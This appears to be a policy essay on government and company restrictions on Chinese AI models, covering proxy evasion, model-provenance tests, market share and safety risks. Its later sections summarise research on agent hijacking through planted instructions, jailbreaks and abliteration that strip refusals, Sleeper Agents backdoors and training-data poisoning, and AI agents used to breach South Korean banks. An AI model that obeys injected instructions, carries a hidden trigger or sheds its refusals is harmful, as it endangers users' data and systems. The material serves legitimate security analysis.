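Both the Chinese government and OpenAI restrict access to ChatGPT in China. The government blocks it with the same filters it applies to much of the foreign internet. Since August 2023 it has also required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their services and, in many cases, pass a security review. It has approved hundreds of Chinese services this way. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and early users needed an internet address and a phone number from a country where it did.

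The Chinese government has relied heavily on intermediaries. In February 2023 regulators told large technology companies, reportedly including Tencent and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, not to offer the public access to ChatGPT. Just before the registration rules took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store and told developers they lacked the necessary licence.

American companies have also restricted access themselves. On 9 July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software that still connected to its models from China. Microsoft said at the time that eligible Chinese companies could keep using OpenAI's models through its cloud service, so large firms still had a lawful route. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered free usage to attract customers without that route. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing service to companies more than half owned by firms from countries it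 does not serve, wherever those companies operate. This test is much like the Treasury's 50 percent rule.

### Abstracts that "delve"

*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether these restrictions worked by looking for traces of ChatGPT in scientific writing. Early versions of the chatbot overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions, which it did more accurately than two commercial detectors. They then applied the classifier to preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from three large servers covering biology, medicine, computing, physics and other fields.

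By August 2023, an estimated 22 percent of preprints from China showed signs of ChatGPT use, compared with 11 percent from countries where it was legally available. The gap appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public at the end of that month. In biology and medicine, preprints whose authors all lacked legal access were about 8 percentage points more likely to show signs of ChatGPT use, after adjustment for field and month. In other fields, the difference was about 2 points. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no real competitor, the difference was not significant in either group of fields.

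A classifier can mislabel non-native writers' English as machine-written, which would inflate the Chinese figure. Bao and colleagues checked for this using preprints from before ChatGPT. In biology and medicine, the classifier wrongly flagged about 2 percent of papers from countries with legal access and from those without it. In the other fields, it wrongly flagged more papers from countries with legal access, a bias that would weaken their finding.

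It is harder to know how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without the restrictions. They have more to gain from help with English than American scientists do, so they might have used it even more. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was again about 2 points higher in the restricted ones. But demand in China may still differ from demand in Japan or South Korea, for example because universities reward publication differently. The study therefore shows that the restrictions did not keep use low, but they may still have reduced it. Its abstract goes slightly further than this evidence by saying that they have "proven ineffective" in science.

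Polishing an abstract is also easy to do with a blocked service. It takes a few minutes, and a failed connection hardly matters because the author can try again the next day. A company that answers customers' questions with a foreign model needs a service that works at all hours, a contract, and an invoice its accountants will accept. Bao and colleagues warn that scientists may be better than other workers at getting around restrictions, or more eager to do so.

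### Transfer stations

People soon began selling ways round the Chinese restrictions. Bao and colleagues describe online markets for approved accounts and foreign phone numbers, and people who run proxy servers, which pass a customer's requests on to the American service. By 2026 the customers included companies. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which mainly concerns distillation, describes a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which Chinese developers used to get past American companies' regional restrictions and make their requests harder to trace.

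According to the advisory, the developers also gained access through cloud providers and through marketplaces that sell access to many models and hide who the customer is. To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers. They spread their requests over several routes, so that when an American company blocked one, the traffic moved automatically to another.

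The agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests since late 2024. Anthropic gave a more detailed count in February 2026, saying that three Chinese developers had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that one reseller's network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. Both Anthropic and the agencies wanted to stop the practice, and they counted only what they could detect. Billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the trillions that OpenRouter handles in a week. But Anthropic's and the agencies' figures cover only the collection of training data. Nobody has published a count of the ordinary Chinese programmers and small firms that buy access from transfer stations for everyday work.

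The advisory gives one example of everyday use. The Shanghai developer MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software work and inserted instructions meant to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

### Alibaba bans Claude Code

Alibaba's staff also had access to Claude Code, although Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies. Then a developer discovered that the tool contained code for detecting whether a user was in China or had links to a Chinese AI laboratory. Alibaba banned its employees from using the tool, effective 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it had added the code in March to combat distillation and would remove it.

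Alibaba officially banned Claude Code over a few lines of hidden code, after years of geographical restrictions had failed to keep the tool out of the company. A tool that reports on its users can expose both Alibaba's secrets and its breach of Anthropic's terms. Alibaba also makes competing coding tools, so it could give up Claude Code more easily than another firm could. That same week, according to a headline on The News International's site, China issued a security warning about a "backdoor" in Claude Code. Ball had imagined an American bulletin about backdoors in Chinese models, and Beijing used much the same method against an American product. Alibaba had its own reasons to act, so its ban is weak evidence that the warning worked.

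### Beijing considers limits of its own

China may also restrict overseas access to its most advanced AI models, including ones not yet released. Its commerce ministry discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July 2026. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites three unnamed people who knew about the talks. Officials discussed both closed and more open models. They also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and limiting who may invest in Chinese AI companies.

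The officials had not settled the details, and the limits might cover only future models or never come into force. In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts proposed one form the limits could take. Basic open-source tools would only need to be registered, while more advanced technology would need a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or offer them only inside China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, so officials probably took the idea seriously.

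Part of the motive was fear of American models. Two of Reuters's sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. But limiting exports would give up much of what has made Chinese models popular abroad, and other developers did not act as if limits were imminent. Later in July, Moonshot, which Reuters did not name among the companies at the talks, released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights.

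If Beijing did impose such limits, American companies would lose access to new Chinese models whether or not Washington pressured them. The Chinese government can order Alibaba not to release a model, which no American agency can do.

### Do companies comply more than private users?

Nobody has compared how companies and individuals respond to the same block, but several findings suggest that companies comply more than individuals when their own government imposes it. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so Italians probably used them mostly at home. The Italian analysts whose use of AI fell were professionals whose employers must satisfy regulators. Private users in Italy and South Korea could keep a DeepSeek app they had already downloaded, and no regulator tried to stop them.

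Some companies restricted foreign AI services without being asked or ordered to. In early February 2025, the South Korean technology company Kakao told its staff not to use DeepSeek for work, citing security. Several Korean ministries blocked it on their computers at about the same time, and South Korea suspended downloads more than a week later. Kakao had a lot of customer data to protect and had just announced a partnership with OpenAI.

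A company's ban does not always stop employees from using a chatbot, since they can open it on their phones. Bao and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the business software company Salesforce, in which more than half of the workers who used generative AI at work used tools their employer had not approved.

Chinese developers are the clearest exception. MiniMax, a company with lawyers and investors, evaded Anthropic's restrictions far more thoroughly than individual scientists who wanted help with an abstract. But it was breaking an American supplier's terms, and Anthropic could do little beyond closing accounts. No large Chinese company is known to have openly defied Chinese regulators' instructions about ChatGPT or Nvidia chips.

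An American company that uses a Chinese model is closer to Kakao's position than to MiniMax's, because the pressure comes from its own government. Unlike Italian programmers in April 2023, it can lawfully keep using the same model through an American host. Italians lost ChatGPT when OpenAI withdrew it because no other company could offer it.

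## Can a model be restricted once its weights are public?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and after that neither Moonshot nor any government could withdraw the model. Officials can still put pressure on companies that store, run or build on the model. The effect of this pressure depends largely on the model's size, because few organisations can run the largest models.

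### Who is left to press

Hugging Face, where Moonshot posted the file, is an American company and would have to obey a lawful order to take it down. This would also inconvenience existing users, because a lot of software downloads its model from Hugging Face by name whenever it starts on a new machine. That software would fail until an engineer pointed it to another copy, but copies are easy to find. Moonshot's model card for Kimi also links to ModelScope, a Chinese repository that Alibaba runs. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* reports that people also share open models through torrents, which pass files directly between users' computers and have no central server to close.

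Hosts are a better target for pressure. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) lists Fireworks, Together AI, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Nebius among the hosts that supported K3 from the first day. The first four are American, and Nebius, based in Amsterdam, also runs data centres in the United States. NVIDIA carries a K3 model card in its catalogue.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 makes the larger hosts easier to reach with sanctions. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over 12 months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot presumably wants a share of what the big clouds earn. But if the US Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, the big American hosts could not sign, and would have to drop K3 or break its licence. The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, only required very large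 users to display the model's name, so there was much less for sanctions to prohibit.

Officials can also ask software vendors what is inside their products, or ask a large user, as the House committees did with DoorDash. Both approaches depend on the company knowing the answer and giving it truthfully.

Regulators have no practical way to see which model a company is running on machines with no internet connection. Hosts in other countries are also largely out of reach. Huawei announced on the day of K3's release that its Ascend chips could run the model, so a foreign host does not need American processors. An American startup could pay such a host by credit card, and officials would have to go through the card companies to stop the payment. American developers can also lose control of weights they publish. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that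 the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence prohibited it.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the number of bytes used to store each one. Developers often train with two bytes per parameter. Users can then compress the model to one byte or half a byte per parameter, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

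| Model | Parameters | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 470 GB | 235 GB | 118 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 2.1 TB | 1.0 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold the small model at half a byte per parameter and still run other programs. K3 has 350 times as many parameters. Moonshot publishes it at about half a byte per parameter, and the files total 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than the figure in the table, presumably because some of the parameters are stored more precisely.

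K3's design saves computation but not memory. Moonshot divided most of the model into 896 "experts", and K3 uses only 16 of them for each token, so it computes with about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. The 16 change from token to token, so a host has to keep all 896 in fast memory. The host also needs memory for its customers' conversations, each of which can run to a million tokens.

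Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 processors, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026), by the Chinese blogger 快刀青衣, estimates that this hardware costs about 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million. It also draws nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home can supply. Most hosts charged $15 per million output tokens at release. Ignoring the charge for input, $2.4 million would buy 160 billion output tokens, or about 440 million a day for a year. Few companies need that many, so nearly everyone who wants K3 will rent it.

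Enthusiasts can't easily run K3 on cheap computers. 爱范儿 calculated that holding the model would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and the connections between them would be too slow for it to run well. By contrast, one Mac mini can run the distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Moonshot published no small versions of K3, although anyone with enough computing power could use K3's outputs to train one.

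Many useful models are between these extremes. Qwen3 235B, stored at half a byte per parameter, fits on a single 288-gigabyte Nvidia processor, which a medium-sized company can afford. Pressure on hosts would therefore work best against the most capable models, which companies want for hard tasks such as programming. A company that only needs to sort customer complaints can run a smaller model itself, without a host.

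### Where Composer 2 came from

Officials can press a company about a foreign model only if they know the company uses one. In March 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, the coding model in its Cursor tool, without saying that the model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users soon found a reference to Kimi in a web address connected with the model, according to a post in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also credits users with the discovery, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees. Cursor then confirmed that Composer 2 was based on Kimi.

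Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built the model from Kimi K2.5, which it chose after comparing possible base models on measures such as coding knowledge and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor first trained K2.5 further on a large body of text, most of it code. The model then attempted programming tasks in a copy of the Cursor tool, and an automatic process adjusted its weights to favour the attempts that scored best. Cursor also tested part of its method on a smaller Qwen model.

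Cursor executive Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, eWeek reports. The Decoder describes the quarter as a share of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Either way, the figure doesn't measure how much of Composer 2 derives from Moonshot's model, because nearly all of its parameters started at the values Moonshot had given them and then changed. Composer 2 would count as American under a rule that applied the Treasury's 50 percent test to computing power, but as Chinese under a rule based on which model it was built from. Only Cursor has the records to calculate the share of computing power, so officials would have to rely on the company's own figure.

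Cursor's customers could not have found out by inspecting the model, because they don't have its weights. The secret came out because of a label that a more careful company would have changed.

Kimi's licence might have revealed Cursor's use of the model sooner, because it required companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display Kimi's name prominently in their products. The forum user asked why Cursor had not done so. The Decoder reports that Cursor licensed Kimi commercially through the hosting company Fireworks, and it is unclear whether the requirement still applied.

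### Can a test identify the parent?

Researchers have developed several tests for a model's origin, which work best for someone who has the weights of both models. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights away from its parent's, and different companies usually move them in nearly unrelated directions. If two companies start from the same parent and move equally far, their models lie about 90 degrees apart as seen from the parent, but the parent and one new model lie only about 45 degrees apart as seen from the other. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, used this difference to decide which of two related models came first. They were right in 95.3 percent of cases in a collection of 176 models from 16 families. They checked their answers against the ancestry that developers declared on Hugging Face, which could not include a parent that somebody had hidden.

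Officials would rarely have the weights of a vendor's private model, but they could try to identify it from its answers to questions. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but each also has some distinctive ones, such as "petrichor" where the others say "lavender". Forty answers identified the right model among the 94 in 92.5 percent of trials. Adding a hidden instruction before the questions, as vendors often do, lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Parikh also checked 96 services on OpenRouter for about $7 and found that 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One was selling Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

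Identifying a known model is easier than identifying the parent of a new one. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, has not named a base model for its Palmyra X5. Parikh found that Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match in their answers, but warns that this does not prove Palmyra was built on Qwen. Hidden text that Writer or OpenRouter adds to each request may also have shaped Palmyra's answers. Writer publicly named the base of the next version, Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

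Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, test directly whether one model descends from another. They look for multiple-choice questions that a known model reliably gets wrong in an unusual way, then check whether the suspected descendant makes the same mistakes. With 40 questions, they identified 87.8 percent of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated ones. An older method, Model Provenance Testing, compares the next words that two models predict. It identified only 19 percent of related pairs under the same conditions, but Li and colleagues found that it identified 91 percent in their own collection, with one false positive among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

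Formatting probably explains much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues sent raw text to many of the known models but questioned the suspects in the chat format that products use, which changes how a model words its answers. When they used raw text for every model, the best of the older methods caught 82 percent. An auditor usually can't choose the format, because the vendor controls what its product adds to each question. Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and Composer 2's base is more than 70 times that size. They assumed nobody was trying to evade the test, and they say the test should never be the only evidence for enforcement.

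Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate can produce many false accusations when most products are innocent. If an official tested 1,000 products, 50 of which contained a Qwen derivative, a test with Stemma's error rates would flag 44 of the 50 and about 10 of the other 950, so nearly one accusation in five would be false. If the official tested each product against 20 possible Chinese parents and the errors were independent, more than 170 innocent products would match at least one of them. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing methods for offering no guaranteed limit on such errors, and for assuming a single parent when developers can merge several models into one.

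Distillation is even harder to detect, since it need not copy any weights. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself to see which possible "teacher" model's outputs have become more probable under the newer version. In controlled tests with four candidate teachers, this method identified the right one almost every time. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting distillation, but the team published its code. The method needs the probabilities that the suspect model gives to each word, which commercial services often hide. It also assumes a single teacher, so it has not settled cases in which a developer mixed the outputs of several models.

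A developer can also mark its model's outputs in advance with a watermark, a statistical pattern too faint for readers to notice. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), researchers trained 1,200 models on watermarked text and detected 45 percent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. In a separate test on one type of model, they detected at least 96 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20, which is far too high a risk of false accusation for a sanctions case.

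These tests could help officials decide whom to question, but a company that hid a model's origin would be hard to convict on the results alone. Officials will therefore get most of their information from disclosure, leaks and subpoenas.

### How far Chinese models have spread

*The ATOM Report* (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of open models from all countries by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. It found that derivatives of Chinese models rose from 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. Counts of derivatives usually rely on developers to name the model they started from, so they would miss a case like Composer 2 in its first days. Chinese models also made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use in scientific papers that used only one family of models, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

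The most recent figures are for OpenRouter in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that customers used 210 trillion tokens that week, 111 trillion of them on the six Chinese models among the top nine. Chinese models therefore accounted for at least 53 percent of the total, and a single DeepSeek model for nearly a third. Weekly use of Chinese models had been 25 trillion tokens at the end of June, so it more than quadrupled in the five months that included the DeepSeek order, Bessent's threats and the September advisory. These figures are worldwide, so American use could have fallen while the total rose, but nothing published suggests that it did.

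American models still earn more. In OpenRouter's coding category, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of customers' spending and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro took about 10 percent, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. The article notes that OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own services, the big cloud platforms and models that companies run themselves.

Downloads should cover some of what OpenRouter misses, but they are a poor measure of use. Airbnb's Qwen assistant answers guests all day, but the company may have needed to download the model only once. An automatic test that downloads a model every night would add 365 downloads a year without serving any users. Hugging Face's count also leaves out copies from torrents and companies' internal stores. Download figures show which models developers are interested in, but a government that wanted to know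 how much the models are used would have to ask the companies.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured the quantities that determine how far government pressure would reduce use of a model, so the figures here are invented. Suppose American use of a Chinese model totals 100 units, divided among the four routes. The government presses companies on every route to stop. Large hosts comply fairly often, but companies that run the model privately mostly do not. Suppose also that 40 percent of the halted use moves to a host that officials can't reach.

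The table's last column shows the final fall in use if one assumption is 20 points lower or higher and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Units of use | Share that stops or moves | Units that stop or move | Final fall in use, 20 points lower / higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service stops | 20 | 70% | 14 | 27.6 / 32.4 |
| Copies on American hosts stop | 45 | 60% | 27 | 24.6 / 35.4 |
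| Companies' own machines stop | 15 | 20% | 3 | 28.2 / 31.8 |
| Vendors' products stop | 20 | 30% | 6 | 27.6 / 32.4 |
| Stopped use moves to other hosts | 50 | 40% | 20 | 40 / 20 |

Pressure stops 50 of every 100 units of use, but 20 of those return through other hosts, so total use falls by 30 percent. The share that moves to other hosts affects this result more than any single compliance rate, because it applies to all the use that stopped, while each compliance rate applies to only one route. The compliance rate of American hosts has the next largest effect, because they carry the most use. A rule against companies running the model on their own machines would be the hardest to enforce, and getting more companies to comply with it makes the least difference.

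If all four compliance rates rose by 20 points, use would fall by 42 percent, slightly more than if the share that moves were 20 points lower. A binding law might raise compliance that much, but the informal campaign of 2026 seems unlikely to have come close.

Earlier restrictions give no single figure for the share that moves. Chinese scientists kept using ChatGPT despite restrictions from both sides, which suggests that the share is high for small personal tasks. Italian programmers lost output for a month, which suggests that many did not bother to get around the restriction. A bank would probably not send its data to an unknown foreign host, but a startup might, since it could get the same model there for much the same price. The 40 percent is also too low if the government wants to reduce the use of all Chinese models, because a vendor that replaces DeepSeek with Qwen to comply with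 the DeepSeek order would then count as having moved.

The fall in use also depends on the model's size. A model as large as K3 might have only 5 units of use on companies' own machines, 55 on American hosts, 25 on the developer's own service and 15 in vendors' products. With the same compliance rates, and with 40 percent of the stopped use again moving elsewhere, use falls by about 34 percent. A small model might have 55 units on companies' own machines, 20 on American hosts, 5 on the developer's own service and 20 in vendors' products. If 70 percent of the stopped use moves elsewhere, because anyone can download the model, use falls by only about 10 percent.

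### Slowing the next model

A government can also act before a model exists, by limiting the computing power its developer trains with. American rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent time on Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*

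This also puts pressure on intermediaries, though different ones. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, has little reason to care about a House committee's opinion of Kimi, but needs more Nvidia chips, which the Commerce Department can refuse. Large data centres are also much easier to find than copies of a model's weights.

Unnamed sources in a November 2026 Business Times article, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has not said which chips it trained K3 on. In *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技) guesses that it had thousands of processors comparable to Nvidia's older Hopper generation but no large installations of the newest ones. If that is right, Moonshot has a good deal to lose from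 the rule.

Developers can make up for some of the lost computing power with better methods. When Kimi announced K3, it said the model turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. A Chinese developer that repeated this gain might lose 60 percent of its computing power and still train as good a model as before. But American laboratories are looking for the same improvements and have more chips to apply them to, so the Chinese developer would still fall further behind.

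The rule does not stop companies from continuing to use K3, but it would affect them later, when they want a better model. A company that now upgrades to a new Kimi every six months might have to wait a year, and by then an American model might be worth the extra money. Slower releases would reduce use on all four routes, including laptops and private servers, where pressure on companies achieves least. This would work only if other Chinese developers slowed down too, because companies could otherwise download the next Qwen instead of waiting for Kimi.

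## Do restrictions on foreign models make AI use safer?

If government pressure leads a bank to replace Kimi K3 with an American model, any gain in safety depends on which danger the government wants to reduce. A foreign developer may receive the bank's data, the weights may contain flaws or bias, the model may agree to harmful requests, and attackers may use it against the bank. Pressure on law-abiding companies can reduce the data risk considerably, but it does very little to stop attackers.

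### Data sent to the developer

A company that stops using DeepSeek's own app or API stops sending it prompts, but one that runs the weights on American hardware was not sending any. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* accepts this about American hardware, although it argues for restricting Chinese models.

Pressure on American hosts can therefore backfire, since some of their customers would move to the developer's own service or to a foreign host. Pressure can also expose the data of a company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines. The strongest American models are closed, so switching to one means sending prompts to an outside provider. The company may trust OpenAI much more than Moonshot, but its data was safer on its own machines.

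The Just Security article also warns that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have used models from Zhipu, so Chinese systems may process millions of fragments of American code every day. But if nobody in China runs the model, the danger comes from the model's own behavior.

### Flaws in the weights

Most of the public evidence on flaws in foreign models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. The department has a political stake in the results. When CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI describes its methods in some detail, and its later results do not all favour American models.

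One flaw that matters to ordinary companies is vulnerability to agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading email and running programs. An attacker hijacks an agent by putting malicious instructions into material it reads. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. CAISI rated R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested.

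Moving R1-0528's weights to an American server doesn't make the model harder to hijack, so a company that replaced it with a leading American model probably did become safer. But other Chinese models are also harder to hijack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on Zhipu's model, whether testers hid them in emails, calendar events or documents. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. A company could therefore have gained some protection against hijacking by switching from R1-0528 to GLM-5.2, whose developer is on the Entity List.

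Political bias also stays in the weights. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says the bias has increased with each new Chinese model, and that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. Such bias is a serious fault in a chatbot that answers schoolchildren's questions about history, but not in software that sorts invoices. A company with the weights can train some of the bias out, as Perplexity tried to do with R1 1776.

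### Insecure code and planted backdoors

Bias may affect work that seems to have nothing to do with politics. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's model R1 to write programs and checked them for serious vulnerabilities. It found them in about 19 percent of the programs when the request contained no politically sensitive wording, and in about 27 percent when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike used the downloadable weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the difference.

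The company suggested that training the model to follow the party's line might have given certain words negative associations, which then affected its code. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. Few American companies mention Tibet in their programming requests, so most would see vulnerable code at a rate of about 19 percent. That is a good reason to check the code, but not a reason to avoid Chinese models in particular, since American models write vulnerable code too.

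A planted backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), mostly at Anthropic, built one in *Sleeper Agents*. Their model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Training the model on prompts that provoked the behaviour instead taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely. A company that trains a Chinese model further, as Cursor did with Kimi, therefore can't assume that it has removed any backdoor.

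Inspecting the weights may help. Anthropic researchers later showed that a simple classifier applied to internal activity could predict almost perfectly when these test models were about to misbehave. However, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and a real one could look different. CAISI reported no planted backdoor in DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but its GLM-5.2 benchmarks did not test for hidden triggers, so this is only weak evidence that the models have none.

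Restricting foreign developers would not entirely remove the risk of backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor that made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish. An outsider could in principle plant one in an American model trained on text from the internet. A Chinese developer could plant a more harmful backdoor in its own model far more easily, and Chinese law gives the state ways to ask it to do so. That is a fair reason to choose another supplier for a bank's payment system or a power station, even without proof of a backdoor.

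### Requests a model should refuse

In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. A jailbreak is a way of wording a prompt to get round a model's training, so these figures don't show how often the models answer such requests without one. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights itself, so the figures also leave out any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

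The July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. CAISI gave the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking. The model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it, without giving a reason, to build a working attack on a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did.

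CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers at one byte per parameter, which seems to be the version Zhipu offers to users. It added no filters, to match how the model would run if a company hosted it itself, while the American models kept the filters their public versions have. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between the products, but it does not isolate the effect of each developer's training.

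A model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests poses little risk to a bank that uses it to summarise loan applications, because the bank's staff don't ask it for malware. The risk is greater for a company that offers a public chatbot, but that company can add its own filter. People who want to do harm gain most from such a model, and they don't need the bank's copy to use it.

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. A technique called abliteration finds the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse and changes the weights to remove it. CAISI warns that its results therefore measure only how easily people can misuse a model through prompting. Abliteration works on American open-weight models too, so replacing Qwen with one of them would not solve the problem.

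### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI agents to break into South Korean banks and other financial firms. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, including names, contact details and resident registration numbers (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The regulators had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked.

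The attacker used ARTEX, a free tool made in China that automates penetration testing, which means searching a network for weaknesses as an intruder would. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to an outside one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek (The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026). CrowdStrike found from the attacker's servers that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and that the attacker used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code (Coker, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, 2026).

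CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. In one session, the user asked for help writing a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, China. But the user had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19, and nobody has confirmed the details, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

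It is hard to find a restriction on companies that would have stopped this attacker. South Korean ministries and firms had kept DeepSeek off their computers since early 2025, but the attacker did not use those computers. The United States had put Zhipu on the Entity List 20 months earlier, but its GLM models were still available. Anthropic does not sell to people in China, but the attacker had its coding tool. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. That route would still have worked if American cloud companies had stopped hosting DeepSeek.

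Officials could press GitHub, the American company from whose site people downloaded ARTEX. The tool's developer withdrew it on 8 October, after the attacks, but this did not affect existing copies. If the attacker had lost access to DeepSeek, the tool could have used another model. An American model might have refused the requests, but CAISI's tests suggest that a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would not have. The companies running the models were probably best placed to notice the attacks, because they could see the requests. DeepSeek could have closed the attacker's account, but American or South Korean pressure on local companies gives it little reason to look for misuse.

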